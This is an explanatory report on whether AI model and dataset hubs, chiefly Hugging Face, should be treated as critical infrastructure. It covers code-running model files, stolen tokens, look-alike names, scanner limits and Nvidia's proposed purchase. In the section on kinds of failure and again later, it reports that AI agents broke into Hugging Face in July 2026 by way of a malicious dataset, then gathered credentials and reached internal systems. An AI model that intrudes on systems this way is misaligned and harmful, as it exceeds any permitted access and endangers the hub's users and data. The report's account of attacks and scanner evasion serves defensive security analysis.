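# Should Model and Dataset Hubs Be Treated as Critical Infrastructure?

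## What is a model or dataset hub, and how do its files end up in running systems?

A model or dataset hub is an online service where people publish, store and download trained AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Training from scratch takes a lot of money and computing time, so developers commonly adapt a model that somebody else has trained. Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest hub, says it hosts over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million applications.

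The policy question is whether governments should treat hubs as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. Each law that uses the term defines it differently and imposes different duties. Much of the answer depends on who can change a file on a hub and what that file can then do on the machine that downloads it.

### What a hub holds

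On Hugging Face, each model or dataset has its own repository, a folder that keeps the history of its changes. The repositories run on Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code. A model repository typically holds the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's layout, and a page of documentation. Some also hold program code. A dataset repository may hold tables, text, images or sound. Hugging Face also hosts demonstration applications, called Spaces, that let visitors try a model in a web browser. Whoever creates a Space can supply almost any program. An artifact is any file or bundle that people publish and download. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through an artifact they download and trust.

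Companies, universities, non-profits and private individuals publish on the hub, and mostly the same kinds of users download from it. Many do both, since developers who adapt a model often upload the result under a new name for others to adapt.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five hubs and found documented scanning of uploads on only one, Hugging Face. PyTorch Hub points to repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub instead of storing models itself. Its software downloads the chosen repository and runs the loading code in it, with no automated security check.

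### From the publisher to the hub

Suppose a university laboratory has trained a speech recognition model, and a software firm wants to build it into a dictation program for hospitals.

To upload the model, the laboratory needs an access token, a secret string that lets a program act on the hub as a given user. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* lists three types. A read token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones. A write token also allows changes to any repository the owner can change, and a fine-grained token covers only the resources the owner selects. A token works in place of a password, so anyone who copies the laboratory's write token from a laptop can publish as the laboratory until someone revokes it. The login command in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* saves a token on the user's machine and renews it automatically. In June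 2026, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) introduced an alternative for publishers who upload from an automated build system. The build system proves its identity to the hub and receives a token that soon expires, so the publisher doesn't need to store a secret.

The firm must therefore trust the laboratory twice over, to be honest and to look after its credentials.

Each upload creates a commit, a recorded change with its own identifier, and each commit triggers a scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through a malware scanner, which can take a few minutes, and the file has no result until the scan finishes. If the scanner finds a file unsafe, the hub warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove it. Other scanners check model files specifically, which is difficult because some legitimate models also contain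 code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* makes this point about an outside service that tries to separate harmful code from harmless code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* calls the company's own check "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

Ideally, the firm would have provenance, a record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. Publishers can provide part of this record by signing their commits with a cryptographic key, but Hugging Face cautions that a signature confirms a file's origin, not its safety.

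Users, platform operators and publishers each tend to assume that someone else has checked the files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes users who rely on the platform's default settings and treat a high download count as a sign of safety. Platform operators rely on publishers to follow safe practices, and publishers rely on the platform to isolate and verify what they upload.

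### Download by name

The firm's developer now writes a line of code containing the model's name, and the software fetches the files. The name can be ambiguous or out of date. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker examined 760,460 models and found 16,477 cases in which developers named the model they built on but not its owner. One popular model, "roberta-base", shared its short name with 39 others, all from different owners. The full names of another 596 models had changed, and anyone using an old name depended on the hub to redirect them.

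Even a full name does not fix the contents. The download functions described in Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* fetch the latest version by default, so a change that the laboratory (or somebody with its token) makes on Tuesday can reach a server that downloads the model on Wednesday. A developer can prevent this by pinning the download to one exact version, either by giving the full identifier of a commit or by recording the file's digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A version label such as "v1.0" is a looser pin, because the repository's owner can move it to a different commit.

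A developer who pins a bad version keeps using it and misses later fixes. Pinning also does not protect against a dishonest or compromised hub if the developer requests a specific commit and accepts whatever arrives. To guard against this, the developer's software has to compute the digest of the received file and compare it with one obtained beforehand.

Many developers seem not to pin model versions. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) report that their detection tool flagged at least one use of a language model without a pinned version in 381 of 692 open-source projects (55%). The count includes commercial AI services as well as models from hubs, and the tool sometimes wrongly flags projects that set the version in another file. The result is therefore better evidence that leaving versions unpinned is common in general than of how often hub users do it.

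A file may pass through several other copies between the hub and the firm. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* explains that the hub serves large files through a content delivery network, an outside company's worldwide set of servers that keep copies close to users. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some businesses reach hubs through an internal mirror. The developer's own machine keeps a local copy and reuses it. Anyone who can tamper with one of these copies can change what the firm loads without altering the laboratory's repository.

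### Loading, and why some formats can run code

A downloaded model does nothing until a program loads it into memory, and what happens then depends on the file format. Pickle, the long-standing format of the programming language Python, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. The loading program carries out these instructions, which can include fetching and calling other functions on the machine. This lets pickle save almost any Python object, which researchers found convenient, but it also means that loading a stranger's pickle file can amount to running a stranger's program. The instructions may have nothing to do with the model, and they run with whatever access the loading program has, which on a company server may include customer data and more tokens.

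Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed as a replacement, leaves out the instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file as a short header, which lists the blocks of numbers in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into place. The design gives a file no way to trigger a function call, and Kellas and colleagues regard the format as secure after independent audits. Safetensors is now the default format on the hub.

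The move away from pickle files is well under way among new models but less so among old ones. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, but it covered only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. Part of the difference arises because the earlier figure includes older models that people still download. Some of the newer pickle files come from well-known publishers such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

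PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building models, now loads pickle files by default with a restricted reader that permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues tested this on 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 15.4% of them at least one model needed a function outside the list. Users have to relax the restriction or do without those models, and the maintainers of at least one library have turned the restriction off so that their models will load.

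Weights are only numbers, so a model also needs code that combines them, which usually comes from a standard library. If a new design contains parts that no library includes yet, the publisher ships Python code with the weights, and the user switches on an option that allows it to run. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. Digregorio and colleagues argue that weights-only files therefore shift the problem of trust to the source of the code. They also found that some formats which describe a whole model as data, and whose makers present them as secure, could still lead the loading software to run an attacker's code. A safetensors file is much safer to load than a pickle file, but a complete model may also come with code. The format also doesn't show how the model will behave, since someone can train a model to give wrong answers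 on chosen inputs and publish its weights in a safe file.

Once the model loads and performs well, the firm deploys it to the servers that run the dictation program. The firm can copy the file into its own storage, so that the program no longer needs the hub, or it can have each new server fetch the model from the hub, which makes the product depend on the hub being reachable. If the model is gated, meaning that its publisher controls access, the production system also needs a token to fetch it. AMD's AI platform, for example, provides secret storage for the Hugging Face tokens that customers use when they deploy or fine-tune such models. The hospital at the end of the chain trusts the firm and, through it, the laboratory, the hub and everyone else who handled the file, very likely without knowing their names.

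### Why the hub opens what strangers upload

Hugging Face scans the files it stores and lets visitors see what is in a dataset without downloading many gigabytes. Its *Data Studio* shows datasets as tables in the browser, with search and charts. To support this, the hub converts the first 5 gigabytes of each dataset to a common format called Parquet, unless the dataset already uses it.

The dataset viewer processes data automatically and in advance. When a user creates or changes a dataset, the system adds a job to a queue, according to the *Developer Guide* for the viewer's software. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* explains that machines called workers then take jobs from the queue, download and process the data, and save the results, so that the page appears immediately when a visitor opens it.

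Converting a table can require running a stranger's code. The engineer who built the viewer recalls in *Dataset viewer on Hugging Face* that in 2021 many datasets were generated by a Python script, which somebody has to run before the data can be seen. Even without a script, the worker has to interpret a file that a stranger designed, and a mistake in the software that interprets it may give that stranger a foothold. Hosted applications expose the hub further, because their purpose is to run other people's programs. The hub therefore faces the same danger as the people who download from it, and does so with every new upload. How much harm can follow depends on how well the company separates the machines that open uploads from its other servers, its databases and its credentials.

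### Kinds of failure

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, define AI security issues as hostile or accidental conditions that undermine confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hub fails in integrity when its files differ from what their publishers uploaded or from their descriptions. It fails in confidentiality when secrets or private data reach people who should not have them, and in availability when users cannot access the service or its files. These failures can occur separately. For example, an intruder may read every private repository without altering any files or interrupting the service.

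Who a failure affects also depends on where it starts. Harmful content uploaded by a user affects the people who choose to download it, and the hub can scan for it, label it or take it down. If an intruder compromises the hub's back end, they may be able to reach any repository or any user's token, so the harm can extend even to people who choose their downloads carefully.

| | Harmful content from a user account | Compromise of the back end |
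|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A stranger publishes an altered copy of a known model as an improved version | An intruder replaces files in other people's repositories |
| Confidentiality | A model file runs code on loading and copies the downloader's passwords | An intruder reads private repositories and stored credentials |
| Availability | A publisher deletes a model that other people's products fetch | The whole service stops, or files disappear from it |

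A token can be stolen from an account holder or from the hub itself. If a thief takes one from the laboratory's laptop, the damage is limited to what the laboratory's account is allowed to do, although users will see a trusted name on the altered file. If the thief takes tokens in bulk from the hub's systems, the hub's back end has failed.

Harmful content can also give an attacker access to a hub's back end. In July 2026 an AI agent system (an agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself towards a goal) broke into Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing workers. From there the intruder gathered credentials, moved into internal systems and accessed a limited set of internal datasets. This breached confidentiality, but Hugging Face found no evidence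 of tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces.

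## How much depends on one hub, and could it be replaced?

The harm from a failure at Hugging Face depends on how many people rely on its files and how soon they could get the same files elsewhere. The latest figures for its size come from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company. Nvidia's announcement lists more than 18 million users, 200,000 companies, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Hugging Face's own earlier figures show fewer models but three times as many datasets, so the two companies may be counting different things.

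These totals are a poor guide to dependence because many models on the hub have few or no users. In data Stalnaker collected in July 2024, more than 5,600 models shared the name "ppo-LunarLander-v2", which comes from a Hugging Face course exercise in which students train a program to land a simulated spacecraft. In the same data, one OpenAI model for matching images with text had 5,827,027 downloads. Download counts are also only a rough measure of use, since an automated test may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a company may download a model once and run it on a thousand servers.

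### Chains of derived models

Many models on the hub are built from other models. One developer fine-tunes a base model (trains it further on new data), another compresses the result to run on a smaller machine, and someone else merges it with a different model. Stalnaker mapped these links by drawing an arrow from each declared base model to the model built on it, then following each chain from its first model to its last.

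The map shows only what publishers declared, and some declarations were unusable. Stalnaker could not match 2,501 base-model references to any known model, or 34,159 dataset references to any public dataset on the hub. In 675 cases, the publisher listed a model as its own base. In another 1,416, the publisher listed a model in the field for training datasets, which may be a mistake or may mean that the model's output was used as training data. Even when the base is clear, publishers often don't say how the new model was derived from it.

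Popular models have these gaps as well. The OpenAI model with 5.8 million downloads had an almost empty documentation page, and Hugging Face staff wrote the pages for two Microsoft models. Only 37.8% of models declared a machine-readable licence. Training data is even harder to trace. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of models on the hub declare their training datasets. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) linked 3,988 language models to 12,180 software projects on GitHub but only 708 datasets.

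If a widely used base model turned out to be compromised, Hugging Face could list the derived models whose publishers had declared the link, but it would have no reliable way to find the rest. A car maker, by contrast, can recall a faulty part because it knows which cars contain it.

### Where flawed models end up

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced the reuse of 16,977 models that Protect AI, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, had flagged by January 2026. The scanner looks for files that can run code when a program loads them, hidden changes to a model's design that alter its answers on chosen inputs, and unsafe operations that start while the model is running. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name. They then used Hugging Face's records to find models derived from the flagged ones and Spaces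 whose code mentioned a flagged model.

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| As the base of another model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

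Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run and often go straight onto production servers. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers had built 24 other models on it, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

The researchers also examined 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories, excluding test code. They found no recurring pattern of programs checking a model's provenance before loading it. Some developers had switched on the option that lets a publisher's code run. A warning on a model's web page does little to protect a program that fetches the model by name, because the developer may have last looked at that page a year ago, or never.

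The counts include mentions in source files of models that the program may never load, and a model can be flagged even if no one acted maliciously. The most-mentioned flagged model, with 976 mentions across 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated testing. But the search could not cover private code, where much commercial use presumably happens.

Inheritance also seems to be a smaller problem than direct use. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a base model, only 57 had a flagged base, so most of the flaws probably entered when somebody built or saved the new model. The 419 derived models had 22,963 downloads in total, or about 55 each on average, and variants of the sentiment model accounted for more than half. The true figures are higher by an unknown amount, because some models don't declare their base and some files weren't scanned.

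### If the service stopped

An outage at Hugging Face would disrupt new servers that download their model at start-up and automated tests that download one each time they run, but not models already running elsewhere. Spaces and some paid services would also go down. According to SiliconANGLE, the company also runs customers' models on managed cloud infrastructure, and those customers would lose a working product as well as a source of files.

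Hugging Face has had short outages, like any large web service, but no one seems to have measured well how much disruption a long one would cause. Nguyen and colleagues counted mentions in code, which doesn't show how many live systems need the hub on a given day.

Several other services could take over part of Hugging Face's role. ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, is the closest equivalent, with models, datasets and demonstration applications. Google's Kaggle hosts datasets and models alongside data science competitions. GitHub suits code better than weights, since it blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes and a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their cloud customers catalogues of selected models. These alternatives are strongest for well-known public models, which probably account for a large share of use. A small laboratory's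 fine-tuned model, or a company's private repository, may exist only on Hugging Face and its owner's disks.

Moving the files would also not be enough, because Hugging Face's software looks for models on its own hub by default. About 61% of the 817 repositories that Nguyen and colleagues examined used either Transformers, the company's library for running models, or its download library. That share is bound to be high because the repositories were chosen for naming Hugging Face models. To switch hubs, developers would have to point their programs at another address, check that the same name there refers to the same model, and replace their access tokens.

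Mainland China provides a partial test of whether developers can manage without Hugging Face. Users there lost direct access to it in 2023, and many turned to ModelScope or to mirrors, which are services that copy the hub's files. Chinese laboratories went on to release some of the most popular open models in the world. Developers could therefore cope without direct access, at least when they had time to adjust and mirrors could still copy from a working Hugging Face. If the hub itself suddenly failed, mirrors could no longer copy from it.

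Firms that have prepared could probably replace the hub's storage service for popular public models within days, while everyone else would take longer. Private repositories, Spaces and hosted models would be much harder to move.

### If the files changed

An altered file may go unnoticed for weeks, whereas an outage is obvious within minutes. During that time, mirrors kept to protect against outages can spread the altered file. Suppose an intruder changes a popular model on Hugging Face on Monday, and a company's mirror copies the hub every night. By Tuesday the mirror holds the altered file, and it may keep serving that file after Hugging Face has repaired the original.

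| Type of copy | If the hub is unreachable | If an intruder has altered files on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Files saved on a developer's machine | Works for models already downloaded | Safe if downloaded before the change, harmful if downloaded after it |
| Company mirror that updates automatically | Works for anything already copied | Copies the altered file at the next update |
| Company store of fixed, approved versions | Works for approved models | Stays safe if approval came before the change |
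| Second hub to which the publisher uploads separately | Works if the publisher keeps it up to date | Gives an independent copy to compare with |
| Cloud provider's catalogue | Works for the selected models | Depends on when the provider copied the file and what it checked |

Anyone who kept a copy of a model from before the intrusion can check for tampering by comparing its digest with that of the file now on the hub, and Hugging Face could restore a damaged repository from a clean copy. There would be thousands of such copies of a famous model, but there might be none of an obscure one. Comparing digests also doesn't help if the attacker tampered with the model on the publisher's computer before it went to either hub.

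Even so, cleaning up would be slow. Hugging Face would have to work out which files had changed and when, then warn the people who had downloaded them or built on them. Many of those people would be hard to identify because of the gaps in documentation. More hubs would make an outage easier to survive, but they would not protect anyone who had already loaded a bad file from Hugging Face. The strongest argument for treating a hub as critical therefore rests more on the integrity of its files than on whether its website stays up.

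### Nvidia's purchase and the Justice Department's question

Investors valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, and the company turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the whole company for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion would go toward retaining employees.

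The deal came less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the hub. Nvidia said its engineering could improve the platform's reliability and safety, but most of its promises concerned openness. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks executives' commitments, lists three from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform will stay open, users will still upload and download what they choose, and the platform will support other companies' chips. A fourth, that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use the hub, comes from statements by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

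Critics doubt that promises can offset the incentives of ownership. Hartford, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the Transformers library "the gatekeeper for model releases" and argued that Nvidia would have reason to favour its own products there even without a conspiracy. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia would also see, weeks before the technology press, which models and datasets customers were choosing.

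On 28 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the US Justice Department was asking similar questions, as summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department reportedly asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" by owning the hub, and whether it could then use the hub against its rivals. The department declined to comment. CNBC confirmed the inquiry but did not report those questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

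The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that the investigation also covers Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. That purchase raised the same worry about access to software that competitors use, and Nvidia made a similar promise to keep that software open.

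By 29 October the department had not publicly issued a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Huang resigned in November, and the board reinstated him within two weeks. On 4 December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval.

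The phrase "a fundamental distribution point" comes from a press report of a question about competition, so it doesn't show that officials regard Hugging Face as critical infrastructure. Competition officials are interested in market power, in this case whether the hub's owner could profit by disadvantaging rival chipmakers or model developers, who would have no equally good alternative. Security criticality concerns the damage that would follow if the hub failed or somebody corrupted its files, regardless of who owned it or how fairly they ran it.

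Market power and importance to national security often go together, since a hub that everyone uses is both hard to avoid and dangerous to lose, but a hub can have one without the other. If three hubs of equal size shared the market, none of them might have much market power, yet an intruder in any one could still reach millions of users. A company that dominates concert ticket sales has market power, but few people would call it critical to national security. Nvidia could make the hub favor its own chips and leave every model file unchanged. If an intruder changed thousands of those files, market shares could stay the same.

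Competition remedies and security duties also address different problems. The Justice Department could sue to block the sale, or settle for conditions that require equal treatment of rival chips, but neither step would make the hub's servers harder to break into. Security duties would not stop the owner from favouring its own products, and the case for them does not depend on whether the sale goes through. The laws that define critical infrastructure set their own tests, which do not depend on a competition inquiry.

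## How have attackers used hubs so far?

Most attackers in the public record opened a Hugging Face account and uploaded files, as ordinary users do. The record contains only two break-ins to the company's own systems, one in 2024 and one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Security companies have flagged tens of thousands of models on the hub as dangerous, but most of those probably did not come from attackers, and very few cases have a documented victim.

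### Models that run hostile code

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) gives the most informative recent count. Its tool, ModelShield, loads a model on an isolated machine, gives it a made-up input and records what the model makes the operating system do, such as opening files, starting programs or contacting other computers. It raises an alarm only if these actions match a known attack pattern. Ali and Case ran it on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle.

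ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but Ali and Case class only two as real-world malware. The other 39 were presumably mostly tests or demonstrations. The first real-world case was disguised as a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the platform's scanners had caught it. The second was disguised as a small add-on to a model and sent information about the user's machine to outside servers.

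Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, including two more real-world cases. That brings the total to four real-world cases in about 329,000 models on the hub, or roughly one in 82,000. ModelShield detected one of the two new cases within an hour of upload, when the model already had 126 downloads. Few people would find a new model from an unknown account that quickly, so many of those downloads probably came from automated programs such as mirrors and scanners.

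The true rate may be higher, because ModelShield misses some attacks. On a test collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious ones (44%). Most of these misses are less worrying than they seem, because 23 of the files ran without doing anything harmful (16 only printed text), four were broken, and one contained no hostile code. The other nine needed Windows or extra software that the test machine lacked. ModelShield could therefore miss attacks aimed at Windows users, and it skips files larger than 5 gigabytes.

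In an earlier study, *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) read the code inside files instead of running it. They spent three months scanning a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Among 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, they identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, dating from March 2022 to June 2024. One script stole the passwords and cookies saved in a user's Chrome browser. But the total also includes experiments by researchers, which are not always easy to distinguish from attacks. One account published ten models that opened remote-control connections to outside servers, but labelled them as research and warned people not to download them.

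Companies that sell scanners give much larger numbers. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models by April 2025. One model can have many issues, and the company counts any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for. That rule is defensible for a scanner, since attackers disguise their code, but it doesn't produce a count of attacks.

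| Count | Scanned | Flagged | What the flag means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | The model could run code or had another suspicious feature |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 models | The code looked malicious on inspection; some were researchers' experiments |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 145,000 models on three hubs | 41 models | The model did something harmful when run; two were real-world malware |
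| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 models | The same; two were real-world malware |

None of these counts identifies a person or company that was harmed. Victims may not know that a model caused the harm, and companies rarely announce such incidents, so the lack of named victims is only weak evidence that no one was harmed.

### Look-alike and abandoned names

An attacker can also use a name that people trust. In May 2026, a repository on Hugging Face imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). It copied the real model's documentation almost word for word but added an instruction to run a program. On Windows, that program stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

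The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the program to treat their computer as fully compromised, but it named no victims, and the download count doesn't show how many people were affected. The inflated numbers could still mislead users who judge a model's safety by its popularity.

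Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes fake organisations on Hugging Face that exploited the names of real ones. The hub lets organisations verify that they control a web domain, which should make imitation harder. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) had done so, though the share may well have changed since. At that level, users can infer almost nothing from a missing verification badge, because most genuine publishers lack one too.

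Attackers can also exploit abandoned names. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name. Programs that still requested a model under that name would then get whatever the new owner had uploaded. If the publisher had moved its models to another account before deleting the old one, users had no warning, because Hugging Face redirected requests from the old name until someone else took it.

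The two researchers, at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered one from each, uploaded their own model and gained access to the machines that ran it. Their demonstration showed that a cloud catalogue may fetch a model's files from the hub instead of keeping an independent copy. They removed the hostile code from their Google test afterwards. After their report in February 2025, Google began checking every day for models whose publisher had disappeared and blocking their deployment.

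### Leaked tokens

An attacker who steals a publisher's write token can alter its repositories directly instead of imitating it. In December 2023 the security company Lasso Security found more than 1,600 exposed Hugging Face tokens, according to TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. The tokens put 723 organisations at risk, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, but the article does not describe anyone using one to alter a model.

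Hugging Face now lets people cancel leaked tokens without logging in, so a researcher who finds a thousand of them can cancel them all without first tracing their owners. This helps only if someone honest finds a token before an attacker uses it.

### Hubs as storage for malware

Some attackers have used Hugging Face simply as a place to store files. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes a fake antivirus app for Android phones, reported in January 2026. The app told users they needed an update, but the update was spyware stored on Hugging Face. Security software often blocks downloads from unfamiliar websites, so attackers prefer a well-known one.

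The Hugging Face repository that attackers used to spread Android spyware gathered more than 6,000 commits in less than a month. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* treats this as a sign of success, but the number of commits doesn't show how many phones the spyware reached. Soon after the repository came down, another appeared under a different name.

JFrog's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* describes an attack from April 2026. A malicious package on npm, the registry for JavaScript software, downloaded its malware from Hugging Face and then uploaded stolen data, including keystrokes, to the attacker's private datasets there.

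These attacks did not involve models and could work on people who had never heard of Hugging Face. Attackers can misuse any service that lets strangers store files in the same way, so the cases are weak evidence that a model hub is critical to the AI industry. They do show that blocking the whole site, a normal response to a source of malware, would disrupt a company that gets its models there.

### The 2024 exposure of secrets on Spaces

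Until July 2026, the most serious known security failure at Hugging Face itself involved Spaces, the applications it hosts. A Space's author can store the passwords and keys it needs to reach other services with Hugging Face as "secrets". On 31 May 2024 (the date given by BTW Media), the company disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to the Spaces platform earlier that week. It suspected that the intruder had been able to read some of the secrets.

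SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reported that Hugging Face cancelled the exposed access tokens and emailed their owners. The company could not cancel keys issued by other companies, so it advised users to replace all their keys and tokens. It also brought in outside investigators and informed the police and data protection authorities. TechTarget could not establish how many users the incident had affected.

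Several of the repairs were meant to limit what an attacker could do with one stolen token. The company made fine-grained tokens the default and abolished organisation tokens, because it was hard to trace who had used an organisation's token. It also said it would retire the older read and write tokens "in the near future", although its documentation still lists both.

### What the scanners check, and why they err

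Hugging Face scans every upload for general malware with ClamAV, a free antivirus program. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, says it can now also spot risky code in common model formats. PickleScan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, lists the functions that a pickle file would call and marks the dangerous ones. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also send the hub their scanners' results. According to Hugging Face, JFrog's scanner analyses what any code in a model would do. The hub shows users the most severe verdict from any scanner.

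Most of these tools read a file without running it, and they raise false alarms because functions that can do harm also have innocent uses. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one common Python function accounted for 91% of the suspicious calls, and none of its 4,231 uses was malicious. JFrog (2025) examined all the models that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe on Hugging Face and judged more than 96% to be false alarms. JFrog was promoting a rival scanner, but independent work had a similar result. Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 between them, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious.

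Running models is not enough by itself to identify the malicious ones. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) recorded suspicious actions as models loaded, but 84% of the models they flagged were false alarms, according to Ali and Case. Their method lacked the context to distinguish harmful actions from ordinary ones. They studied the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories and reported a 2% margin of error. That margin would be valid only for a random sample, so their results may not apply to obscure uploads, where an attacker is more likely to hide.

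Ali and Case compared several tools on the test collection of 336 files, which Kellas and colleagues had assembled for PickleBall, their own tool.

| Tool | Method | Caught, of 84 malicious files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for dangerous functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan, from Protect AI | Looks for dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Looks for dangerous functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
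| PickleBall | Blocks every function that the model's library doesn't need | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches for attacks | 47 | 0 |

There were 16 false alarms in 252 files, and real malware is so rare on the hub that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. The scores also depend on what counts as malicious. For example, a file that calls a dangerous function only to print a greeting counts as a detection for PickleScan and a miss for ModelShield. Ali and Case recommend using both approaches, which looks manageable because one copy of ModelShield can check about 4,850 models a day.

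Scanners miss attacks mainly because they recognise only the functions, patterns and file formats they were built to recognise. Digregorio and colleagues tested this on Hugging Face with the company's permission. They had found six previously unknown flaws in two toolkits that advertise safe loading. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded one file to exploit each flaw. The hub labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and the sixth never got a label because one scan didn't finish. None of the scanners supported the format of the two "Safe" files, so the label meant only that no scanner had found a problem. The hub also labelled two harmless files "Unsafe" that contained code that did nothing. The test was small and used unusually difficult files, and the toolkits' maintainers have since fixed the flaws. Other researchers have also got malicious files past the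 hub's scanners.

Labels affect how careful people are. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners. Switching on the "safe mode" setting in one toolkit raised their average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number who worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. Google's security team told the researchers it does not consider the setting reliable enough to be a security boundary. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for developers in general.

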